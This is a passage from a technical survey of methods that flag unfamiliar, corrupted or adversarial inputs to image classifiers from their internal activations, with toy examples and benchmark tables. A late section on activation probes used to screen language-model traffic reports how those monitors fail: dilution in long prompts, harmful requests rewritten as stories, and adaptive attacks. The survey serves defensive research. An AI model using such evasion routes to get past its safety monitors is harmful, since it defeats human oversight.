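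4. Reduce the scores of these classes accordingly, and give the amount removed to the unknown class.

The formulas for the class with the i-th highest score are

F(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ)

ω = 1 − F(d) · (m − i)/m

where τ, λ and κ are the fitted Weibull parameters of that class. Its new score is ωz, and the unknown class gets the sum of all the removed amounts (1 − ω)z. (The published pseudocode has 1 − F in place of F, which would penalize typical inputs instead of outliers, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Softmax then runs over the known classes and the unknown one. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

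Suppose the toy logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, m is 3, and the input has an outlier probability of 0.9 for both cat and dog. The cat score drops to 2 and the dog score to 1.4, while the ship score stays at 1. The unknown class gets a score of 3.6 and the highest probability, 72%.

The vector that Bendale and Boult call "penultimate" holds one number per class, so in the terms used here it consists of logits. OpenMax in this form therefore can't distinguish the two toy cat images, which have identical logits, but the same steps also work on h.

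OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns that people can't recognize but networks label with near certainty. It handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. OpenMax was very good at rejecting fooling images, but it usually failed to reject images from unseen classes that were close variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark.

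### Energy and clipped activations

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 5, 2 and 1 and the logits 1, −2 and −3 both give cat a probability of 93.6%, although the second set is much lower overall. That difference may matter, since an unfamiliar input often matches the learned features only weakly and so gets low logits. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), preserves it:

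E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energies in the example are −5.07 and −1.07, and the higher value is the more suspicious one.

Energy fails when an unfamiliar input drives a few penultimate neurons unusually high, because these can inflate the logits. *ReAct* (2021) limits the damage by clipping every activation at a constant c before the final layer:

h̄ = min(h, c), z̄ = Wh̄ + b

A typical choice for c is the 90th percentile of activations on the training data. The detector then computes the energy, or another output score, from z̄. Suppose an unfamiliar image gives the toy classifier the activations (5, 5, 0, 0). Its energy is −5.70, so it looks more familiar than the first cat image, whose energy is −5.07. Clipping at 3 leaves the cat image's energy unchanged and raises the unfamiliar image's to −3.72, so the unfamiliar image now correctly looks less familiar than the cat.

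Clipping doesn't help with the second toy cat image, (3, 1, 9, 9). Its last two activations fall from 9 to 3 but still cancel, so the logits remain 5, 2 and 1.

### Directions that the training data don't use

A score can catch that image if it measures directions of h that the final layer ignores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which the training activations vary, and a detector can measure how much of a new h lies outside them. ViM, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) describe it in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, combines this residual with an energy term. With the main directions as the columns of a matrix P, the residual is

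r = (h − o) − PPᵀ(h − o)

where o is a fixed origin chosen to make the constants b drop out. ViM converts the residual's length into an extra logit and computes its softmax probability:

z₀ = a‖r‖

score = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The constant a scales the extra logit to the typical size of the largest real logit. Suppose the toy training data vary only in the first two neurons and a is 0.5. Then the first cat image has no residual and scores 0.6%, while the second has a residual of length 12.7 and scores 79%.

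*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) explains when such a residual can detect unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs must leave some directions unused, and unfamiliar inputs must have a component along those directions. Logits fail the first condition because they have only as many dimensions as there are classes, and training spreads them over all of these. Penultimate activations often meet it because, in well-trained networks, they gather in about as many dimensions as there are classes, which is far fewer than the number of neurons. Whether unfamiliar inputs meet the second condition has to be tested empirically.

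### How OOD inputs differ from adversarial ones

An attack pushes an input's activations out of its true class's region and into another's, whereas the activations of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input aren't directed at any class and depend on which learned features the input happens to contain. An input with few of these features may produce low logits. An unusual combination of features can place it between class clusters or outside the main directions of variation, and an input that closely resembles a known class may land in the middle of that class.

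This difference has a large effect on softmax confidence. On four collections of OOD images, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87. On adversarial images made with PGD, its AUROC was 0.03, because the adversarial images nearly always got higher confidence than clean ones. The perturbations were large, up to 0.1 per colour value. Flagging unusually high confidence would have caught these images, but it would miss most OOD inputs and any attack that stops just across the decision boundary.

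Energy is probably no better than confidence at detecting adversarial inputs, because an attack that raises the logit of a wrong class also lowers the energy. ReAct can help only if the attack relies on a few extreme activations.

Detectors based on distance to the training data transfer more naturally from out-of-distribution to adversarial inputs. Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis detector for both, and nearest-neighbour scores also apply to both, though the poor results against PGD on CIFAR-10 show that this can be unreliable. OpenMax should detect some adversarial inputs. In an example from Bendale and Boult, an attack made the classifier label a hammerhead shark as a "scuba diver", and OpenMax rejected the image because its pattern of scores didn't match a scuba diver's. They expect OpenMax to miss an attack that changes the label from hammerhead to great white shark, but they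 ran no systematic test on adversarial images.

ViM's residual may also reveal standard attacks, for the same reason distances can. But Seleznova and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft inputs whose hidden activations resemble those of familiar data.

Raghuram and colleagues detect adversarial inputs by comparing them with classes other than the predicted one. This comparison has no equivalent for out-of-distribution inputs, because they don't belong to any of the classifier's classes. For example, an image of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs has no original class to identify.

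### Unfamiliar inputs among the known classes

All these scores depend on the network representing unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. Training doesn't guarantee that, because it only optimises the network to separate the known classes. If ear shape were enough to tell cats from dogs, the penultimate layer could discard everything else. A fox with cat-like ears would then produce the same activations h as a cat, and no score computed from h could flag it.

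Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, argued that earlier layers are better than the penultimate layer for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They plotted the penultimate activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier in two dimensions. The known classes formed ten small clusters, and images from other datasets were hard to separate from these clusters. In an earlier layer, the known classes formed one cluster with the unfamiliar images around it.

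Their detector averages the size of the activations in each channel of a layer and fits a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around a single set of points. They tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest error on a collection of OOD images. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes), this gave the following AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC |
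|---|---|
| One-class model, early layer | 0.98 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.74 |

Abdelzad and colleagues also used TinyImageNet to choose the layer, so this comparison favours their method. But the same layer was also the best on three other datasets, so the choice wasn't specific to TinyImageNet. A more serious concern is that they shrank the TinyImageNet photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Early layers respond to fine texture, so the detector may have partly detected traces of the resizing.

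More recent results suggest that no single depth is best. Krumpl and colleagues used example OOD images to train a detector that weights the Mahalanobis distances from several layers. It gave more weight to shallow layers for microscope images of tissue, middle layers for video from inside the body, and deep layers for ImageNet. This kind of detector averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on medical images but only 0.54 on ImageNet.

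Their own method, PRISM, avoids the choice. It joins the activations of several layers into one vector, finds the main directions with PCA, and multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the residual outside them. It needs no OOD examples. Average AUROCs on three kinds of images were:

| Detector | Everyday photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
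| Softmax confidence | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ReAct | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| ViM | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Energy and ReAct do much worse on medical images than the scores that compare h with the training data. Of PRISM's two parts, the residual alone does better than the distance alone on medical images (0.96 against 0.91) but much worse on ImageNet (0.76 against 0.90).

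### GradPCA and the effect of pretraining

GradPCA looks for unused directions in the network's gradients instead of its activations. It first reduces the logits to one number, such as their average, and computes how this number would respond to a small change in each weight of the last hidden layer. In a well-trained network, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients. GradPCA averages the gradients of each class, finds the main directions of these averages with PCA, and scores a new input by

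s = ‖PPᵀ(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

Here g is the input's gradient, ḡ is the overall mean and P holds the main directions. A score near 1 means the gradient lies almost entirely within the main directions, and the method flags inputs with low scores.

Seleznova and colleagues compared networks first trained on a larger image collection with networks trained only on the task itself. They report AUROC and "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. In OOD research, "positive" usually means familiar, whereas in attack detection it means bad. FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and lower is better. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over several OOD collections:

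| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 0.94 / 28% | 0.82 / 66% | 0.90 / 37% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.91 / 43% | 0.75 / 62% | 0.44 / 81% |
| Energy | 0.86 / 58% | 0.68 / 78% | 0.84 / 57% |
| ReAct | 0.81 / 59% | 0.61 / 86% | 0.82 / 54% |

GradPCA was the most consistent method, though not the best in every column. The others could fail badly, as when ReAct's AUROC fell to 0.21, far worse than chance, on a CIFAR-100 network without pretraining.

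Seleznova and colleagues conclude that detectors that model the familiar data do better with pretraining, while those that look for abnormal outputs do better without it. The Mahalanobis and energy results on ImageNet fit this conclusion. The GradPCA results on ImageNet don't, because GradPCA models familiar data but does better without pretraining. These results are also averages over collections such as textures, scenery and plants, which are mostly unlike the training classes.

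### Close and distant classes

Unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones are harder to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this, built from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. Some images in ImageNet's validation set show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 such images from 522 unlisted classes. These images came from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. They are also an unusually hard selection, because people had already mistaken them for known classes.

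Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, the best detector on each collection had these scores:

| OOD images | Relation to ImageNet classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Distant | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Distant | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Distant | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Close | 0.967 | 16.9% |
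| SSB-hard | Close | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Very close | 0.842 | 65.0% |

An operator would probably do worse, because they can't know in advance which detector will work best on unfamiliar images. A stronger network helps only a little. The lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k among the eight classifiers was 64.4%, compared with 80.2% for ResNet-50.

The labels "close" and "distant" are not entirely objective. In the first five rows, they follow OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD divides its ImageNet tests by how hard the inputs are to detect, so the close ones are harder partly by definition. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists iNaturalist as close, although it is the easiest collection in the table. The two groups also overlap in difficulty. *Vendi Novelty Scores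 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 42.9% on Textures and 41.9% on NINCO for its detector on a smaller network.

A detector may miss an out-of-distribution input because the network does not represent how it differs from the known classes, or because the detector does not pick up that difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, names for unlisted classes and flagged images that matched these names better than the known ones. The FPR95 was 51.3% with names suggested by a language model and 6.0% with the correct names. SigLIP2 therefore represents the difference, and the hard part is knowing which unlisted classes to look for. A classifier trained only to separate its own classes may retain less of this information.

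## Training a detector on activations from correct and incorrect predictions

Most of the scores so far describe normal activations and flag whatever departs from them. A designer who has examples of the classifier's mistakes can use them more directly:

1. Run inputs with known true classes through the trained classifier, including the kinds of bad input that the detector should catch.
2. Store the activations for each input, with the label 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right.
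3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to predict this label from the activations. The first classifier stays as it is.
4. Choose a threshold on held-out data.

The same steps work with SHAP values in place of raw activations.

The simplest detector of this kind is a weighted sum:

s = w · h + b

Suppose that misclassified inputs in the training data tend to activate the third and fourth neurons of the toy classifier. Training the detector might then produce w = (0, 0, 1, 1) and b = −5. The first cat image scores −5 and the second scores 13, so the detector flags only the second, even though both have the same logits.

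With a distance measure, an unusual value in any neuron counts as suspicious, whereas a trained detector can give more weight to the neurons that behave differently when the classifier is wrong. But the detector depends heavily on which errors its training data contain.

### Early detectors of attacked images

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an early detector on hidden activations. They labeled attacked images 1 and originals 0, regardless of whether the classifier got them right. The detector was a small network that branched off from one of the classifier's layers. They measured its accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and original images, so guessing would score 0.5.

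On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 0.8 for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 0.9 for those that reduced it to below 10%. A middle layer worked best against FGSM and BIM, and a later one against DeepFool.

Detectors trained on one attack did not always work on another. These are accuracies on ten ImageNet classes:

| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM (L2) | Trained on DeepFool (L∞) |
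|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| BIM (L2) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

DeepFool looks like the best attack to train on here, but on CIFAR-10 detectors trained on it transferred poorly, and those trained on BIM transferred better. *SafetyNet* (2017), which proposed a rival detector, reports that attacks absent from training easily fooled Metzen and colleagues' detector.

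On ImageNet, a detector trained on BIM attacks with small L2 perturbations did no better than chance at detecting them. A detector trained on perturbations three times as large scored 0.78 on the same images. The activations did contain evidence of the attack, but the first detector had not learned to use it, so a low score from a trained detector is weak evidence that the activations lack this information.

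Metzen and colleagues also built a detector-aware version of BIM that increases the classifier's loss and the detector's loss together. At some settings, it reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Training the detector on such attacks raised its accuracy to more than 70%.

### One detector for four kinds of error

Gorbett and Blanchard used the right-or-wrong label from the steps above. They counted clean images that the classifier classified correctly as good inputs, and adversarial, out-of-distribution, corrupted, and misclassified clean images as bad inputs.

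The detector is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the weighted sum that separates correct from incorrect predictions with the widest margin. Its input is the penultimate-layer activations followed by the softmax probabilities in descending order. For the first toy cat image, this would be (3, 1, 0, 0, 0.936, 0.047, 0.017). Because the probabilities are sorted, the fifth entry is always the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. For a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, the input has 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities.

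The detector uses the same weighted sum for every class, so it can't flag an activation as suspicious for a ship while accepting it as normal for a cat. The class-by-class distances allow this distinction.

Gorbett and Blanchard report an AUROC of 0.941 on ImageNet, 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.973 on CIFAR-10 for all four kinds of error together. The last two figures come from classifiers trained with Outlier Exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes for those images. The SVM scored 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.969 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary classifiers.

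The table gives the scores for ordinary classifiers by kind of error. Each cell shows the AUROC of the SVM, followed by that of softmax confidence alone. Every row except the last has its own SVM, trained on that kind of error. (For ImageNet, the published table appears to swap the headings for AUROC and average precision. The values here follow the 0.941 in the paper's abstract.)

| Bad inputs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
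|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but misclassified | 0.939 / 0.930 | 0.847 / 0.860 | 0.898 / 0.853 |
| OOD (SUN, photographs of scenes) | 0.989 / 0.928 | 0.994 / 0.876 | 0.983 / 0.830 |
| Corrupted | 0.982 / 0.945 | 0.994 / 0.895 | 1.0 / 0.927 |
| FGSM | 0.980 / 0.830 | 0.999 / 0.998 | 1.0 / 0.949 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.991 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 0.908 | 0.930 / 0.890 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 1.0 / 0.916 | 0.887 / 0.855 | 0.875 / 0.870 |
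| PGD | 1.0 / 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.990 | 0.996 / 0.990 |
| All together | 0.969 / 0.925 | 0.931 / 0.886 | 0.941 / 0.881 |

The activations help least with clean images that the classifier gets wrong. For these, the SVM barely beats confidence on CIFAR-10 and does worse than it on Tiny ImageNet, although it does better on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified only 475 test images, which is very little data for fitting 2,058 weights.

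The activations help most when the classifier's confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions. Gorbett and Blanchard selected wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 to which the classifier had given a probability above 0.99999, excluding those caused by PGD. Confidence separated these errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.51, while the SVM trained on activations reached 0.92.

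PGD is unusual because a separate SVM detects it almost perfectly, but the joint SVM fails to. The classifier's average confidence was close to 100% on PGD images, compared with 80% on correctly classified ImageNet images and between 25% and 93% on every other kind of error. The 0.990 for confidence alone on ImageNet must therefore come from flagging high confidence, whereas in most other rows low confidence indicates an error. Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD needs a separate detector. An operator would then have to run both detectors on every input and accept false alarms from both.

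They also tested how the joint detector copes with a kind of error that is absent from its training data. On CIFAR-10, they trained it on three kinds and tested it on the fourth:

| Kind left out of training | AUROC when left out | AUROC when included |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (OOD) | 0.987 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| Clean but misclassified | 0.863 | not given |
| FGSM | 0.822 | 0.999 |

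Results decline most for the FGSM attack. It was also the only attack in this test, so the detector had no other attack to learn from, and the result is little evidence of how well detection transfers between attacks.

Gorbett and Blanchard do not claim that their detector resists other attacks, or even the same attacks with different settings. They expect an attack on the penultimate-layer features to defeat it. They cite LOTS as an example, an algorithm that alters an image until its internal features resemble those of a chosen target. Its designers built it to break OpenMax, but the same approach should work against an SVM that uses penultimate-layer features.

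### What the label "erroneous" merges

The classifier gets all four kinds of bad input wrong, but their activations need not be otherwise alike. Gorbett and Blanchard trained further SVMs that separated clean misclassified images from FGSM images, from CIFAR-100 images and from corrupted images, each with an AUROC of 1.0. The joint detector therefore has to separate correct predictions from several quite different groups, and the PGD results show that one linear boundary may not be enough.

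More troublingly, the SVM perfectly separated clean misclassified images from corrupted misclassified ones. The classifier is wrong about both, so the SVM must be using traces of the corruption. In the main experiment, all the good inputs are clean images from the original dataset, while most of the bad ones come from another dataset or have been processed. A detector could therefore score well by recognising an image's source or processing, without detecting errors.

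Gorbett and Blanchard also trained an SVM to separate corrupted images that the classifier got right from corrupted images that it got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.956, against about 0.8 for the classifier's confidence. Both groups are corrupted images, so the SVM's success can't come from a difference in origin, and the activations do reflect errors to some extent. But the corruptions come in five strengths, and stronger ones cause more errors, so part of the score may come from detecting how badly an image is damaged.

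This also shows why it matters to exclude harmless perturbations. The main detector's training data contain no perturbed or corrupted images with the label 0. If its weights respond to blur, it will flag a blurred ape that the classifier correctly calls an ape, and a test set without such images won't show this false alarm. In their main tests, Metzen and colleagues instead counted every attacked image as bad, even if the classifier still got it right, so a high score in one set of results doesn't imply a high score in the other.

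Testing on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions also overstates how reliable the detector's alarms would be when errors are rare. On ImageNet, the joint SVM wrongly flags 27.7% of correct predictions when it catches 95% of errors. In a balanced test, 77% of its alarms are therefore real, but only about 3% would be if one prediction in 100 were wrong.

The combined AUROC also depends on how many adversarial, OOD, corrupted and misclassified images Gorbett and Blanchard chose to include. Many classifiers rarely face an attack, and most of their errors are probably ordinary misclassifications, which are among the hardest errors in the table to detect.

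### Storing the activations of mistakes

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, used right and wrong predictions without training a second classifier on them. Their monitor, also called SENA, measures distances, but it uses the classifier's mistakes to set the threshold. For each class, such as cat, it works as follows:

1. Run all training images of cats through the classifier and store their penultimate activations in two sets, one for cats it labelled correctly and one for cats it labelled as something else.
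2. Estimate the density of the correct set and keep only the activations in its densest parts as representatives. This saves memory and removes outliers.
3. Compute the distances between representatives, and the distances from representatives to the misclassified cats.
4. Find where the two sets of distances overlap, and set the threshold to the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the overlap.

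When the classifier labels a new image "cat", the monitor computes the image's average distance from the representatives and flags the image if that distance exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the distances between representatives are 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the distances to misclassified cats are 3.5, 6, 8 and 9. The overlap lies between 3.5, the smallest distance to a misclassified cat, and 7, the largest distance between representatives. It contains 4 and 6, which have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 6.

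The cat monitor has to catch images of other things that the classifier mistook for cats, but the stored mistakes are images of cats that it mistook for something else. The classifier also makes few mistakes on its own training images, so some classes may have hardly any to store.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitor in 38 experiments and counted an alarm as correct only if the classifier was wrong. All monitors had to set their thresholds from training data. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between alarms and actual errors, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for random alarms. It isn't comparable with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. One competitor was Outside-the-box, an earlier monitor that flags activation patterns unlike those recorded for the predicted class in training. The results for adversarial inputs were:

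| Images and attack | SENA | Outside-the-box | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| SVHN, FGSM | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

SENA won all three comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost all three to Outside-the-box on SVHN. The two did about equally well on unfamiliar classes. On images with changed brightness, blur or rotation, Outside-the-box was better overall, but both raised many false alarms. These results don't consistently support Ferreira and colleagues' view that using incorrect predictions as well as correct ones is an advantage.

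Some misclassified training images had activations closer to the representatives than some correctly classified images did, so no threshold on this distance can separate such cases. This explanation of why the task is hard may be their most useful finding.

### Predicting hits and misses

In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained a small network, or "prober", to predict from penultimate-layer activations whether a classifier's answer is correct. They used only ordinary test images, with no attacks, corruptions or unfamiliar classes, and kept the natural proportions of correct and incorrect answers, so their test complements Gorbett and Blanchard's.

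| Dataset | Hits per miss in the test | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 13 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 6.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

In the MNIST row, the AUROC is 0.98 but the average precision is only 0.40, which shows how much the proportions matter. This is still far better than random flagging, which would have an average precision of about 0.02. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. On Fashion-MNIST, the prober was right 92.3% of the time, but always answering "hit" would have been right 92.9% of the time.

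Misses were even rarer in the prober's training data than in its test data. For Fashion-MNIST, there were 38 hits per miss in training and 13 in the test. Joung and colleagues tried to compensate by giving each miss twice the weight of a hit. Gorbett and Blanchard avoided this mismatch by training their detector on held-out images, but this left fewer mistakes to learn from.

Joung and colleagues found that, on all four datasets, the classifier had been clearly more confident about the images the prober marked as hits than about those it marked as misses. They conclude that the prober detects the classifier's uncertainty. It is therefore unclear whether the prober adds anything to softmax confidence, which the classifier already provides. They did not report a score for confidence on the same images, and the results of Gorbett and Blanchard suggest that any gain on ordinary mistakes may be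 small.

The prober can also produce a kind of explanation. Joung and colleagues used a generative model to alter digits that the prober had marked as misses, changing each image to raise the prober's score for "hit". The classifier got 25% of the original digits right and 90% of the altered ones. The changes show which strokes had confused it. However, an attacker could follow the same gradient to make a wrong answer look like a hit.

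### Probes on language models

By 2026, AI companies were using detectors of this type, usually called probes, on large language models. These probes are trained to separate harmful requests or answers from harmless ones, not to predict whether the model is right. They need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens every conversation with a linear probe and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used about one fortieth of the computation needed to run a large classifier on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found that a simple linear probe trained on short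 prompts missed 99% of harmful requests hidden in very long ones, because averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal. A probe that takes the highest average over short stretches of text missed 3%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from Reflection AI, trained a probe on about a million labelled passages. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On isolated requests, though, language models did better at low false positive rates.

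The laboratories differ on how well probes withstand attackers. Anthropic's summary of its system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic. Their chosen probe missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, and they say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model and found that the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. The image detector of Metzen and colleagues also did well until attackers took it into account.

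## Tracking how activations change from layer to layer

An attack has to change the label while leaving the input almost unchanged, so a small difference must grow into a large one between the first layer and the last. A detector can look for this growth, or for a conflict between early and late layers, instead of judging one layer's activations alone.

Attacks show up at different depths, which is another reason to look at several layers. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to compress and rebuild the activations of clean images at several layers. If a network rebuilds an input's activations badly, those activations don't follow the patterns of clean images. FGSM images already stood out after the first block of layers, while images made with DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or PGD looked normal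 through several layers and stood out mainly near the end.

### Labels that change late

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) proposed an early detector that labels an input at each layer by its five nearest neighbours among clean images, giving a sequence such as bear, ape, ape, ape. It also estimates from clean images how often the label changes from one layer to the next. Changes are common in early layers, where the classes overlap, and rare in late ones.

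Suppose the label changes for 30% of clean images after the first layer, for 10% after the second and for 2% after the third. The sequence bear, ape, ape, ape then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 26%. An adversarial ape photo might produce ape, ape, ape, bear, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.3%. Both sequences contain one change, but in the second it comes after the third layer, where changes are rare. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors adds up mismatches over all layers, so it doesn't account for this difference.

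Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The classifier got only 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong, but these made up 30% to 40% of the false alarms. Without them, the AUROC rose to 0.95. An operator who wants to catch any kind of error would count those alarms as successes. Katzir and Elovici tested only this attack, and they relied on the nearest-neighbour step to deny attackers a usable gradient. The attack by Raghuram and colleagues obtains a gradient by replacing that step with a smooth substitute.

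### Where a perturbation grows

Yun and colleagues measured the growth directly by comparing each clean image x with an altered version x′ at every layer k:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

Here zₖ is the layer's activation vector and Dₖ is the number of activations in it, so dₖ is the average squared change per activation. If d is 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6 in four successive layers, the growth factors A are 2, 1.5 and 20, and the last factor is 85% of their sum.

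For each step, they set an upper limit on normal growth using random crops, flips and noise. They tested four networks on each of three datasets. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered images. The 3.6% figure is low partly because the limit was set three standard deviations above the average for those same harmless changes. The largest step accounted for 70% of an attacked image's total growth on average.

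The location of this step depended on the network and the images. On CIFAR-10, it was most often between the penultimate layer and the logits. On CIFAR-100, it was between the last two blocks of layers. On ImageNet, it was between the last two blocks for the two ResNets, but between the input and the first block for the two VGG networks. A designer therefore can't assume that one layer chosen in advance will work for every network and set of images.

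### Rebuilding earlier layers from the last one

A working detector can't calculate these growth factors, because it never sees the clean version of an attacked image. Yun and colleagues therefore look for inconsistencies within a single input:

1. Choose a range of hidden layers that ends just before the penultimate one. For each, train a small network on clean images to rebuild the layer's activations from the penultimate activations.
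2. Run the new input through the classifier, rebuild the chosen layers, and calculate the squared error eₖ at each.
3. Combine the errors into a score that is high if they are large and concentrated in a few layers.

If an attack makes the classifier label an ape photo "bear", the penultimate activations resemble those of a bear. The rebuilt earlier activations should then resemble a bear's too, while the actual ones still come from an ape. The score is

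RT = (log n − H) · log( (1/n) Σₖ eₖ )

where n is the number of rebuilt layers. H is the entropy of the errors after softmax has turned them into shares, and it equals log n if all errors are the same. Four errors of 2 therefore give a score of 0. The errors 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but give a score of 0.78.

This test can't check the step from the penultimate layer to the logits, which is where attacks on CIFAR-10 often grow most. A second test covers it by applying a few learned transformations to the image. Training selects transformations that change the activations of clean images but hardly affect the classifier's output. The score is the average over these transformations of

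log( H(p) · change in output / change in activations )

where H(p) is the entropy of the original class probabilities, which is high if the classifier is undecided. An input scores high if its label is unstable even though its activations barely move.

To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each among the scores of clean images and converts the rank to a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. It then squares the two numbers and adds them. An input at the 97.7th percentile on one test and the 84th on the other is about 2 and 1 standard deviations above the mean, so its combined score is about 2² + 1² = 5. Clean images average 2.

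The table gives AUROCs for the two tests and for BEYOND, a rival detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself using a separate pretrained network:

| Images and attack | Rebuilding test | Output test | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
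| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined score reached 1.00 against FGSM and AutoAttack and 0.96 against Square. On ImageNet, it reached 0.98 against FGSM and 1.00 against PGD, but only 0.91 against Carlini-Wagner, which was lower than either test achieved alone. This may be because squaring also makes unusually low scores count as suspicious. BEYOND performs more consistently across attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it adds about 12 times as many parameters as the classifier has, while the combined detector adds 1.5 times as many.

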